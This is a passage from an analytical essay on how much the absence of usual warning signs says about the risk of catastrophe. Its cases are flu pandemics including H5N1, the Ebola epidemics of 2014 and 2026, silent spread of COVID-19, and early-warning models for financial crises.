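Influenza A viruses, which caused every known flu pandemic, have two main surface proteins, haemagglutinin (H) and neuraminidase (N). Virologists number the versions of each protein and use the numbers to name subtypes, such as H1N1 or H5N1. The immune system recognises a flu virus largely by these proteins, so people who have had one strain usually have some protection against its close relatives. Hardly anyone is protected against a virus with an unfamiliar H protein.

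Such viruses caused the pandemics of 1957 (H2N2) and 1968 (H3N2). Both carried genes from bird flu and were first noticed by doctors in East Asia. In *An Influenza Epicentre?*, Shortridge and Stuart-Harris (1982) proposed that pandemic viruses tended to arise in southern China, where people live close to ducks and pigs. H5N1 bird flu closely matched this pattern when it spread through Asian poultry from 2003. By the end of 2009 it had killed 282 of the 468 people known to have caught it, according to the World Health Organization's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026).

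Specialists usually left an awkward case, the 1977 return of H1N1, off the list. H1N1 was not a new subtype, but after an absence of twenty years it spread around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to it before.

### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified a new H1N1 virus in two children in southern California. It was already causing outbreaks in Mexico, and on 11 June WHO declared a pandemic. In *Origins of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic in swine in Mexico* (2016), Mena, Nelson and colleagues traced the virus to Mexican pigs, in which flu viruses from North American and Eurasian pigs had mixed.

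Virologists had long suspected that bird and human viruses could mix in pigs, and American doctors had reported a handful of people with pig flu in the years before 2009. But few countries tested pigs systematically, and the ancestors of the 2009 virus circulated unnoticed for years. Hardly anyone had used the lack of a new subtype to predict that there would be no pandemic. The harm came mainly from watching one pathway much more closely than another.

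The label "H1N1" was misleading because it covers a large family of viruses. About a fifth of the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) in the new virus's H protein differed from those in the seasonal H1N1 then circulating. Both proteins descended from the 1918 virus, but the human version had changed much more than the pig version. Older people had been exposed to early forms of the human virus, which were more similar to the pig virus. Hancock, Veguilla and colleagues (2009), in *Cross-Reactive Antibody Responses to the 2009 Pandemic H1N1 Influenza Virus*, tested stored blood and found high levels of antibodies against the new virus in 34% of people born before 1950, but only 4% of those born after 1980.

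In 1976 virologists classed the H protein of pig viruses like this one as a separate type, Hsw1, but in 1980 WHO merged it into H1. Under the older names, the 2009 virus would have counted as a new subtype, meeting the precondition. A better precondition would have been "a virus to which most people have little immunity", which blood tests can measure. As with Egypt's aircraft in 1973, defining the precondition by its purpose would have made the catastrophe less likely to happen without it.

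### How many died, and what counts as a pandemic

Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, but most people who die of flu are never tested. In *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic influenza A H1N1 virus circulation*, Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues (2012) estimated that the pandemic killed about 285,000 people, with a range from roughly 150,000 to 575,000. Seasonal flu kills at least as many people in many individual years, but it mostly kills the old, whereas about 80% of those who died in the pandemic were under 65.

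The modest toll led to a dispute over whether the 2009 outbreak should be called a pandemic. WHO's 2005 plan had defined its alert phases in terms of a new subtype, so on a literal reading it did not cover a new strain of H1N1. WHO's revised plan, published in April 2009, referred to animal viruses and mixtures of animal and human viruses. WHO's website had also said that a pandemic brings "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Doshi (2011) reports in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* that WHO removed these words in May 2009, after a journalist asked about them. Critics accused WHO of loosening the definition, which mattered because declaring a pandemic activated some governments' vaccine contracts. WHO replied that its formal definition had always depended on spread, not severity.

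A forecaster who said in 2008 that there would be no pandemic the next year was wrong if "pandemic" is defined by spread, but arguably right if it requires enormous numbers of deaths. Any count of failed reassurances about pandemics depends on which definition is used.

### Fort Dix, 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died of flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The CDC found he had a swine flu virus related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Thirteen soldiers fell ill with confirmed infections, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught the virus, so it was clearly passing from person to person. Hardly anyone under 50 was likely to be immune. In March the head of the CDC, David Sencer, listed these facts in a memo and wrote, "These are the ingredients for a pandemic."

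President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people between October and December, but the virus never appeared outside the base. The campaign stopped after doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis, with about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

The next health secretary asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) they criticised "overconfidence by specialists in theories spun from meager evidence". They also found that officials had decided in March both to make the vaccine and to use it, although only the first decision was urgent. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had raised the idea of storing the vaccine until the virus appeared elsewhere but did not press it.

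Waiting would have been useful because each month without cases outside Fort Dix was evidence against a pandemic. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pandemic seemed 10% likely in March, and that if one was coming, there was only a 30% chance of seeing no cases outside Fort Dix by the end of the summer. If none was coming, seeing no such cases was almost certain. The likelihood ratio is about 0.3, so a summer without them should have lowered the estimated risk from 10% to about 3%.

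A likely explanation for the virus's disappearance is that it spread too slowly. *Transmissibility of swine flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (Lessler, Cummings and colleagues, 2007) estimated that each infected soldier passed it to about 1.2 others. In places less crowded than an army barracks, the figure may well have been below one, which is too low to sustain an outbreak.

The table sets this false alarm beside the more recent viruses that did spread worldwide.

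| Virus | New subtype? | First noticed in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957, H2N2 | Yes | East Asia | Pandemic |
| 1968, H3N2 | Yes | Hong Kong | Pandemic |
| 1976, pig virus | Yes, under the names then in use | New Jersey | No spread beyond one base |
| 1977, H1N1 | No | China and the Soviet Union | Worldwide spread, mostly among the young |
| 2009, H1N1 | No, under the names in use since 1980 | Mexico and California | Pandemic |

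Many more new viruses have infected people without causing a pandemic than this table shows. WHO's *Avian Influenza Weekly Update Number 1059* (2026) lists eight subtypes of bird flu that have infected people in its Western Pacific region. One of them, H7N9, infected 1,568 people from 2013 and killed 616, but the region has reported no cases since 2019. New subtypes therefore infect people in Asia fairly often, usually without causing a pandemic.

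### What 29 quiet years can show about H5N1

Scientists knew of H5 viruses only in birds until May 1997, when a three-year-old boy in Hong Kong caught H5N1 and died, as *Clinical Course, Laboratory Findings, and Tissue Distribution of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* recounts. The outbreak there led to 18 confirmed infections. The virus has infected people ever since and has probably passed between people in a few families, but it has never spread widely among people, and perhaps it cannot.

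The lack of an H5N1 pandemic so far is weak evidence for this on its own. If the chance of one has been the same every year, p, then the chance of 29 years in a row without one is (1 − p)^29.

| Yearly chance of an H5N1 pandemic | Chance of 29 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 75% |
| 2% | 56% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 5% |

The record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of up to about 10%. If the chance were any higher, a run of 29 quiet years would happen less than one time in twenty. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of quiet years, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 quiet years.

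The 10% is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the actual risk. The world has had four recognised flu pandemics since 1900, or about 3% a year from all flu viruses together, so the risk from H5N1 alone is probably well below 10%. This conclusion comes from the base rate, and the years without an H5N1 pandemic add only a little support. Suppose someone in 1997 thought it 50% likely that H5N1 could never cause a pandemic, and put the risk at 2% a year if it could. After 29 years without one, they should be about 64% sure that it can't, and their estimate of the risk for the next year should fall from 1% to about 0.7%.

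Treating all 29 years alike is also questionable, because a virus has more chances to adapt to people in years when it infects more of them. WHO's table records no human cases in 2018 and 81 in 2024. About 1,000 known cases without a pandemic are consistent with a risk of up to 0.3% per case, or about 22% in a year with 81 cases. These upper limits are rough, because many infections go unrecorded and testing has varied, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on whether one counts years or infections.

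"H5N1", like "H1N1", covers many different viruses. Veterinarians first found it in American dairy cattle in March 2024. The lineages now in cattle have a record of less than three years without a pandemic, which alone rules out only yearly pandemic risks above about two thirds. Experience with older H5N1 viruses is still relevant, but how relevant depends on how similar they are to the cattle lineages, which we can't tell from the shared name.

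### H5N1 in late 2026

H5N1 has reached many more animals than in the 2000s. According to *Spatial association of seabirds and aquatic birds with highly pathogenic avian influenza*, it has infected more than 500 species of bird and at least 70 of mammal. Barbezange, Ducatez and colleagues (2026) report in *Avian influenza overview June–August 2026* that it reached mainland Australia for the first time in 2026 and spread there from wild birds to land carnivores and marine mammals. In the United States it had infected 1,088 dairy herds by 1 March, according to a joint assessment by the UN's food and health agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health (FAO/WHO/WOAH, 2026). A trade newspaper quoted by Hogvet51 (2026) in *H5N1 Moves Southwest to Oregon Dairy Cattle* put the total at 1,232 by 10 November.

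Known human cases are still rare. WHO counted 1,002 between 2003 and early August 2026, of which 479 were fatal, though the true death rate is probably lower because mild infections are easy to miss. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) counted 76 American cases of H5 flu from April 2024 to 27 November 2026, according to figures reproduced in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). Of these, 46 people had been exposed to dairy cattle, 24 had been exposed to infected poultry farms, and three had no known contact with animals. A dairy worker in Washington State died on 1 November, the first reported death after exposure to infected cattle or their surroundings, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) says that the United States has found no spread from person to person.

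| Agency | Risk to the general public | Risk to people exposed to infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Low | Low to moderate |
| CDC | Low | Moderate to high |
| ECDC (for Europe) | Low | Low to moderate |

None of these ratings is a probability. Yearly chances of 0.1% and 2% could both be called "low", although they would justify very different spending on vaccines.

WHO considers sustained human spread unlikely because the viruses "have not acquired the ability to efficiently transmit between people". This reasoning is stronger than pointing out that the viruses have not caused a pandemic so far, because a flu pandemic requires efficient spread between people. The joint assessment adds that laboratory studies have generally not found efficient spread through the air, and that the viruses would need further genetic changes to achieve it.

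But this condition can change quickly, as Sadat's requirements did in 1973, and health agencies may not see the change in time. In 2009 the new virus was already passing between people when laboratories first identified it. H5N1 lacks this ability today, which is good evidence that it will not cause a pandemic in the next few weeks, but much weaker evidence about the next ten years. The joint assessment warns that its rating could change rapidly.

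A low risk from H5N1 also does not rule out a pandemic from another flu virus. WHO's *Influenza at the human-animal interface* (2026) records three people infected with flu viruses from pigs in just over two months of early 2026. Each person had a different subtype with a familiar name (H1N1, H1N2 or H3N2).

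## Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

Before 2014, Ebola had never infected more than a few hundred people in one outbreak. When it appeared in Guinea that spring, WHO cited this record to calm people. In January 2020, health officials similarly expected the new coronavirus to spread from people who were visibly ill, because its close relative, the SARS virus, had done so. Officials were mostly right about the past outbreaks, but Ebola had reached a region where it could spread much further than before, and the new coronavirus did not behave like SARS. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and COVID-19 has killed at least seven million by official counts.

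### Ebola's record before 2014

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. Doctors first recognised it in 1976, in Sudan and what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and there were about two dozen known outbreaks before 2014. The largest, in Uganda in 2000–2001, had about 425 cases. Most outbreaks began in remote villages, though one in the Congolese city of Kikwit in 1995 had about 315 cases. According to WHO's *Factors that contributed to undetected spread of the Ebola virus* (2015), health workers brought each outbreak under control within three months.

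By the end of March 2014 Guinea had 122 suspected Ebola cases. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that had worked on almost all recent Ebola outbreaks, called the epidemic unprecedented because patients were scattered across four areas of the country as well as the capital, Conakry. MSF's coordinator in Conakry said in *Mobilisation against an unprecedented Ebola epidemic* (2014) that earlier outbreaks had been "much more geographically contained".

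WHO's spokesman, Gregory Hartl, disagreed the next day. "This fits the pattern of all previous Ebola outbreaks," he told reporters, according to the broadcaster VOA. He pointed out that Uganda's outbreak had been much larger and that Ebola had previously reached another capital, Libreville in Gabon. UN News' *UN health agency working to contain Ebola outbreak in Guinea* reports that he did not think the outbreak was big enough to call an epidemic.

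Hartl was comparing the number of cases so far with the final size of earlier outbreaks. But every large epidemic has only 122 cases at some point, so the low number was weak evidence of how this one would end. MSF's evidence was better. Health workers stop Ebola by finding everyone a patient has been in contact with, which is much harder when patients are spread over five places, including a city of two million.

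Like the record of American house prices, two dozen small outbreaks were also too short a record to rule out a rare disaster.

WHO soon sounded more worried. In *West Africa Ebola outbreak among 'most challenging' ever*, Fowler (2014) quotes Keiji Fukuda, a WHO assistant director-general, calling the outbreak "one of the most challenging" the agency had faced. Then the outbreak seemed to fade. An update in late April, reprinted by Infection Control Today, reported that the situation in Guinea had "improved significantly" and that several areas had gone more than three weeks without a new case. Anyone who had believed Hartl would have felt vindicated, as Zeira's admirers did in May 1973.

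Hartl had said that the virus had not spread to other countries, since Liberia's few suspected patients had caught it in Guinea and several tests in Sierra Leone had come back negative. But WHO later concluded that infected people had carried it into both countries by 23 March, and that nobody had detected or investigated those cases. The epidemic eventually had more than 28,000 cases, over 65 times as many as Uganda's.

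### What was different in West Africa

The size of the 2014 Ebola epidemic was due mainly to the places the virus reached, not to changes in the virus. Its genes differed from those of earlier Ebola viruses, but WHO reported that this did not affect how it was transmitted, how long people were infectious or what share of them died.

One factor was the delay in recognising the disease. A small boy in a Guinean village fell ill on 26 December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until 21 March 2014, according to WHO's *Origins of the 2014 Ebola epidemic* (2015). The early symptoms look like malaria, and no doctor in the region had treated Ebola before. Doctors in central Africa knew to suspect it and where to send samples.

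WHO also cites estimates that people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone travelled about seven times as much as people elsewhere in the world, often across borders to find work or food. Health workers tracing a patient's contacts could not easily follow them into another country. When one country began to recover, patients from its neighbours came looking for empty hospital beds and started new chains of infection.

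The virus reached all three capitals, where it spread quickly through crowded slums. Civil wars had left few hospitals and only one or two doctors for every 100,000 people. Nearly 700 health workers had caught Ebola by the end of 2014, and more than half of them died. The virus also spread at funerals where mourners touched the body, but this had happened in earlier outbreaks too.

None of these differences had to be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that each Ebola patient infects 0.3 people for every day spent outside an isolation ward. If patients enter a ward after three days, each infects 0.9 others, and an outbreak of 100 cases shrinks to about 35 in the tenth round of infection. If they enter after five days, each infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round has about 5,800 cases. The size of past outbreaks was therefore a poor guide to how large the next could be, because the same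 virus can produce a small outbreak or a huge one depending on whether each patient infects slightly fewer or slightly more than one other person.

Some of the dangers were obvious at the time. On 3 April, Green (2014) reported in *The Lancet* that the health systems of Liberia and Sierra Leone were unprepared for Ebola, and that working with three governments would make the response harder. Earlier outbreaks had stayed small partly because they were remote and doctors recognised them quickly. Hartl's argument depended on those conditions also holding in Guinea, and it was already clear that they did not.

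However, Ebola could reach a crowded city without causing a disaster. In July 2014 a sick traveller flew to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, but health workers traced the traveller's contacts and stopped the outbreak at about 20 cases. WHO's *One year into the Ebola epidemic* (2015) says that Senegal, and probably Mali, also contained imported cases.

### Ebola since 2014

Hartl's kind of reassurance has usually been right since then. Twelve Ebola outbreaks began between 2017 and 2025, and eleven ended with fewer than 200 cases. In 2025 Uganda had an outbreak of 14 cases and Congo's Kasai province had one of 64. The exception, in eastern Congo from 2018 to 2020, had about 3,500 cases in an area where armed groups were fighting.

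Another Ebola epidemic began in eastern Congo in 2026, caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that the epidemic began in February but that the authorities did not declare it until 15 May. Doctors mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and laboratories at first tested for the more common type of Ebola.

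Congo had more experience of Ebola than any other country. This outbreak was its 17th since 1976, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Epidemic in the DR Congo* (2026). In 2015 WHO had partly blamed the West African disaster on inexperience, and contrasted it with central Africa's trained staff and working laboratories. Anyone who concluded that inexperience was a precondition for a large epidemic would have been falsely reassured about Congo, because its experience was mostly with other types of Ebola, and a test for the wrong type comes back negative. Congo also had several of the other conditions present in West Africa, including late detection, weak health services and large numbers of people on the move.

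By 2 December 2026 Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up about 80% of patients' known contacts, below their 95% target, and insecurity was getting worse. The virus also reached Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria. A WHO committee praised Uganda for controlling it quickly, with no new cases after mid-July, and by mid-November Kenya and Nigeria were counting down to the end of their outbreaks.

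If outbreaks before 2014 are included, a forecaster who always predicted fewer than 500 cases would have been right about 36 times out of 39. But the three outbreaks the forecaster got wrong account for more than nine in ten known Ebola cases. The 92% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm relying on the forecast would cause.

### The claim about silent spread

On 28 January 2020 the United States had five confirmed cases of the new coronavirus. At a press conference that day, Anthony Fauci, the head of the government's infectious disease institute, was asked about reports from China that people without symptoms could spread it. Even if some did, he said, "asymptomatic transmission has never been the driver of outbreaks" of any respiratory virus, according to WUWM's *As China's Coronavirus Cases Rise, U.S. Agencies Map Out Domestic Containment Plans*. Canada's chief public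 health officer, Theresa Tam, told members of parliament that such spread was possible but probably rare, and very unlikely to drive an epidemic, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

If they were right, health workers could control the disease by finding and isolating people who were ill. That had worked against SARS, which killed about 800 people in 2003. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) explain why in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. The amount of SARS virus in a patient's body peaked five to ten days after the first symptoms, so doctors had time to isolate patients before they became very infectious. Detailed studies of SARS clusters had found no confirmed case of someone spreading it without symptoms.

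MERS, a related disease that people mostly catch from camels or in hospitals, also seemed to spread between people only when the infected person was ill. It has infected about 2,600 people since 2012 without causing a sustained epidemic, so the same reassurance has been correct so far.

But SARS and MERS were only two cases, and four other coronaviruses, which usually cause colds, were less reassuring. WRVO reported in *Does The New Coronavirus Spread Silently?* (2020) that Jeffrey Shaman, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, had found these viruses in the noses of people who reported no symptoms, though he could not tell whether those people were infectious.

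Fauci's broader claim about all respiratory viruses was harder to defend, because measles and flu were known to spread from people who weren't visibly ill. Fraser and colleagues had estimated in 2004 that 30–50% of flu transmission happens before symptoms. The historical record would also understate silent spread, because health workers mostly test people who are ill and are likely to miss it when a healthy-looking person starts a chain of infections.

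### When isolating the sick is enough

Whether silent spread is the main "driver" of an epidemic turns out to be the wrong question. Fraser and colleagues worked out how much of it is enough to defeat isolation. Their answer depends on two numbers:

- R0, the average number of people each case infects at the start of an outbreak, before anyone is immune or takes precautions.
- θ (theta), the share of those infections that happen before the infected person has symptoms, or that come from people who never have any.

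If health workers isolate everyone perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, each case infects only R0 × θ others. Here R0 is the number of people each case would infect without isolation, and θ is the share of those infections that occur while the case has no symptoms. The outbreak shrinks if R0 × θ is less than one, so θ must be below 1/R0. If R0 is 2.5, the limit is 1/2.5, or 40%.

In practice isolation is never perfect. If it prevents a fraction e of the infections that would happen after symptoms appear, then

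infections per case = R0 × (1 − e + e × θ)

The table shows the largest share of silent transmission at which isolation alone can still stop an outbreak.

| R0 | Perfect isolation | 90% effective | 75% effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 26% | 11% |

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues estimated an R0 of 2–4 and a θ below 11%. Even with an R0 of 4, the limit on θ under perfect isolation is 25%, which left a wide margin for error. Delays reduce that margin, because any infection that happens before a patient is isolated counts as if it had happened before symptoms. In Hong Kong, SARS patients often waited two days or more before going to hospital. Late isolation also contributed to the spread of Ebola in West Africa, although Ebola patients hardly ever infect anyone before they fall ill.

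The limit explains how Fauci could be right that people with symptoms drive outbreaks but wrong to find that reassuring. If 45% of transmission is silent, people with symptoms still cause most infections. But with an R0 of 2.5, each case silently infects about 1.1 others on average, so the epidemic keeps growing even if everyone is isolated as soon as symptoms appear.

### How much COVID-19 spread silently

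Researchers in Hong Kong soon estimated that 44% of COVID-19 transmission happened before symptoms appeared, according to The Irish Times' *How the world missed the silent spread of the coronavirus*. They compared the dates on which patients fell ill in 77 pairs where one had infected the other. Symptoms appear about five days after infection on average, according to CDC's *Presymptomatic/Asymptomatic Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020). So if Anna infected Ben and he fell ill only two days after she did, she probably passed on the virus about three days before she had symptoms.

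Luca Ferretti and colleagues at Oxford used 40 such pairs and a mathematical model to estimate that 46% of transmission came from people who had not yet developed symptoms and another 6% from people who never did. In 2021, Michael Johansson and colleagues at the CDC built a model from published estimates of when people are infectious. They assumed that 30% of infected people never have symptoms and are three quarters as infectious as the rest. In their model, 35% of transmission came from people who had not yet developed symptoms and 24% from people who never did, for a total of 59%.

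These figures are uncertain. Studies of pairs can overstate the silent share, because isolating patients prevents some of the infections that would have happened later in their illness. The CDC figure depends on its model's assumptions. The Irish Times gives a range of 30–60% across models that used data from Hong Kong, Singapore and mainland China. With an R0 of 2.5, perfect isolation might have stopped an epidemic if the silent share was at the bottom of that range, but isolation that was 75% effective would have failed across the whole range.

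Silent spread made COVID-19 harder to control, but not impossible. Fraser and colleagues had pointed out that when isolation is not enough, health workers can also trace patients' contacts and quarantine them before they feel ill. But this takes far more tests and staff, and it only works if people accept that someone who seems healthy may be infectious.

### The evidence in early 2020

Evidence of silent spread emerged within days of Fauci's statement. On 27 January Camilla Rothe, a doctor in Munich, found that a German businessman had caught the virus from a visiting Chinese colleague who had seemed well. Rothe's team published the case three days later. On 3 February the journal *Science* called their report flawed, because officials who interviewed the visitor by phone had concluded that she did have mild symptoms, which she had put down to jet lag. Tam cited the correction as a reason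 to doubt that people without symptoms were spreading the virus.

The correction hardly mattered for controlling an epidemic. Someone who mistakes the disease for jet lag will not stay at home, and an airport temperature check may not catch them either. Fraser and colleagues had noted that θ depends on which symptoms count. If people isolate only when they have a fever or a cough, an infection passed on by someone who just feels tired is included in θ. The Munich case therefore remained evidence against relying on isolation alone.

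The next finding from Munich undermined the comparison with SARS more directly. On 4 February Clemens Wendtner, who was treating the city's patients, reported that they had much more virus in their noses and throats than SARS patients, and had it much earlier. The slow rise in virus levels had given doctors time to isolate people with SARS. The new disease lacked that slow rise, so the success of 2003 was no longer a good reason to expect the same result.

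Later that month virologists found the same small mutation in two Munich patients. Their only known contact was passing a salt shaker in the company cafeteria, when neither had symptoms. By mid-February, 355 people on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship quarantined off Japan, had tested positive, and about a third of them had no symptoms. On 27 February Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on the coronavirus, still called transmission by people without symptoms "very rare".

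By 5 February, Fauci had changed his mind and accepted, on the word of Chinese colleagues he trusted, that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. But WRVO reports that he still did not think this explained its rapid spread in China, and he repeated that such transmission had not been the main driver of past outbreaks. Accepting that it happened should have weakened the comparison with SARS, because nobody had confirmed a case of SARS spreading from a person without symptoms.

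Officials had understandable reasons for caution. The reports were few and some were disputed, most countries could not test many healthy people, and some officials feared that governments would give up on isolation and contact tracing if they heard that these might not be enough. Michael Libman, a doctor in Montreal, told The Irish Times, "If this is true, we're in trouble." Such fears were a reason to be careful about announcing the reports, but they had no bearing on whether the reports were true.

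Some governments did prepare for silent spread. Singapore and Australia quickly quarantined travellers who seemed healthy, and did far better than countries that did not, although both could also control their borders more easily than most of Europe. At the end of January the United States announced a quarantine for people returning from the worst-affected part of China, and Fauci cited the Munich case to support it. So he took silent spread seriously enough to support a quarantine for travellers, even while he was telling the public that it did not drive epidemics.

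Steven Van Gucht, who headed Belgium's COVID-19 scientific committee, said officials had expected to manage the spread in nursing homes by watching for symptoms and asking sick people to stay at home. But people with hardly any symptoms brought the virus in, and nearly 5,000 residents died.

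## How often crises and wars come without the usual warning signs

Ebola, COVID-19 and the earlier cases show that a catastrophe can come when its usual preconditions are absent, but not how often that happens. Early-warning models can help estimate how often, because researchers test them on quiet periods as well as disasters. In three large studies, the absence of an alarm lowered the odds of a catastrophe by between an eighth and three quarters, with the smallest reduction in the strictest test.

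### Currency crises after 1996

Shortly before the Asian crisis of 1997, several economists published models for predicting currency crises. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) refitted three of these models to data from before the crisis and tested how well they would have forecast it.

The most successful model, by Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, follows 15 monthly figures, such as exports, the central bank's reserves and the exchange rate. A figure counts as a signal when it is extreme for that country, for example in the highest 20% of its past values. The model adds up the signals, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. It then estimates the risk of a crisis within 24 months from how often one followed a similar total in the past. Berg and Pattillo counted an estimated risk above 25% as an alarm.

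| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis | Total | Share followed by a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 | 37% |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 | 24% |
| All observations | 122 | 338 | 460 | 27% |

There was no alarm in 75% of the observations that came before a crisis and 85% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.88, which means the absence of an alarm gives almost no reassurance. It lowered the risk of a crisis from 27% to 24%, and would lower a 4% risk only to about 3.5%.

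Even that small effect is uncertain. Each observation is one country in one month, so a single crisis can appear in the table many times. The 460 observations cover 20 months in each of 23 countries, and the 122 that preceded a crisis could come from as few as seven countries. Berg and Pattillo report that the alarms did better than guesswork, but their test treats all 460 observations as independent. With a tenth as many independent observations, the same percentages could easily be due to chance.

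A rare warning sign can be excellent evidence of danger even if its absence is almost no evidence of safety. When Berg and Pattillo raised the threshold to 50%, the model gave only six alarms, and a crisis followed five of them. But it gave no alarm in 96% of the observations before a crisis, so the absence of an alarm barely lowered the odds of a crisis (the likelihood ratio was 0.96). People who have seen a warning sign come before disasters may mistakenly assume that its absence is equally informative.

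The model put the risk of a crisis in Thailand and in Indonesia below 17% throughout 1996. It ranked Thailand 16th and Indonesia 18th out of 23 countries, but Thailand had the worst crisis and Indonesia the third-worst. Brazil and the Philippines stayed above 30% all year, but neither had a crisis in 1997 by the model's definition.

The other two models gave no useful forecasts. One, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, had explained 69% of the differences in how badly 20 countries suffered after Mexico's currency collapsed in 1994. Berg and Pattillo tried several versions of it on the 1997 crises, and the best explained 5% of the differences in countries' rankings. Tornell later made small changes to the model and fitted it to the Mexican episode alone, and its results matched 1997 well. But he made the changes after 1997, so this was not a true out-of-sample test.

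IMF staff continued to track such early warning models from 1999, and the results were again mixed. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo report in *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (2005) that one long-range model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on another was unclear, and two short-range models from private firms generally did poorly.

### Financial crises after credit booms

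The absence of a warning sign was more informative in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), a study of banking crises in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues looked for times when debt and asset prices had both grown fast over the previous three years. A country had a business boom if growth in company debt, relative to the size of the economy, was in the top fifth of all observations and share price growth was in the top third. It had a household boom if the same was true of household debt and house prices.

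A crisis began within three years in 45% of cases after a business boom and 37% after a household boom. In normal times, when neither debt nor asset prices had grown unusually fast, the figure was about 7%. The gap mostly shows how dangerous booms are. Comparing the 7% with the average for all years, about 12%, better shows how reassuring normal times are.

Greenwood and colleagues also counted each crisis once, which avoids the overlap in the currency study. Of 50 crises, 32 came within three years of a boom of either kind and 18 (36%) did not. Their 2020 working paper put the share without a boom at 37%. Of the 1,231 years in which no crisis began, 969 (79%) had no recent boom. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a boom is therefore about 0.46, the same as for Finley's forecasts of "no tornado". The absence of a boom lowers the estimated risk of a crisis starting in a given year from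 3.9% to 1.8%.

When Greenwood and colleagues used a broader definition of a boom, fewer crises came without one, but the absence of a boom was only about as reassuring as before. They counted a boom whenever debt growth was in the top two fifths and price growth in the top two thirds. The number of missed crises fell from 18 to nine. But these milder booms also came before 59% of the years in which no crisis began, so booms were absent before far fewer of those years too. The likelihood ratio hardly changed, at 0.44.

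Seven of the nine crises that even the broader definition missed came soon after an earlier crisis, as in Turkey in 1994, Japan in 1997 and Portugal in 2011. Lending is unlikely to be booming in a country whose banks have just been in trouble, so the absence of a boom there is weak evidence of safety. Adding "a recent crisis" to the list of preconditions leaves only two of the 50 crises without any. But this adds a precondition to fit crises that have already happened, as economists did with short-term foreign debt after 1997, so the new list needs testing on later crises.

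Germany had a crisis in 2008 although its own debt and asset prices were far from boom levels the year before. At that time, about a third of the countries Greenwood and colleagues studied were in a business boom, and a similar share were in a household boom. When the researchers added these worldwide figures to their model, Germany's estimated risk of a crisis within three years was 37%. Anyone who checked only for preconditions inside Germany would have missed the danger from abroad.

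The United States, by contrast, had been in a household boom since 2002. American officials were reassured in 2005 because house prices had never fallen nationwide, which is a different precondition from the one in this study. The boom was also an imprecise warning, because the crisis began in 2007 and the warnings of 2002 and 2003 therefore count as false alarms by the three-year standard.

These results are mostly in-sample. Greenwood and colleagues chose their indicators after the 2008 crisis had shown that debt and house prices mattered, and they set the cut-offs using data from the whole period. When they recalculated the cut-offs each year from earlier data only, the extra risk fell from 30 to 24 percentage points after a household boom and from 38 to 34 after a business boom. The pattern also held when they ended the analysis in 2000. They add that the idea was not hindsight, because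 economists were blaming crises on credit booms decades before 2008. This is a fair defence, but the likelihood ratio for future crises is probably somewhat closer to 1 than 0.46 is.

The count of missed crises also depends on whose list one uses. Reinhart and Rogoff's list, for example, includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that are not on the list behind these figures.

### Which countries suffered in 2008

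*Predicting Crises, Part II* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) found hardly any preconditions that explained which countries suffered most in 2008. It compared how 107 countries fared on economic growth, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings, and tested more than 60 suggested causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier. Only a large rise in share prices before the crisis reliably predicted a worse outcome. The rise in house prices from 2003 to 2006 did not, and neither did the quality of bank regulation.

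Other economists soon reported more success, so Rose and Spiegel (2010), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, tested nine of the causes those economists had identified. They checked each cause against seven measures of the crisis's severity in six groups of countries. Countries with current account surpluses or slow growth in bank lending before the crisis did somewhat better, though the results varied by measure and group. Fixed exchange rates and large reserves made no consistent difference.

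These results are compatible with those of Greenwood and colleagues, although they seem to conflict. Rose and Spiegel mostly tested suggested causes one at a time, while Greenwood and colleagues found that debt growth was a weak predictor alone and a strong one only when combined with rising asset prices. Greenwood and colleagues also studied when crises begin, over more than sixty years, while Rose and Spiegel compared countries in a single crisis. If the trouble started in the United States and spread, as Rose and Spiegel think possible, conditions inside each country may have had little to do with how badly it suffered, an explanation that fits Germany's experience.

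### Civil wars and the collapse of governments

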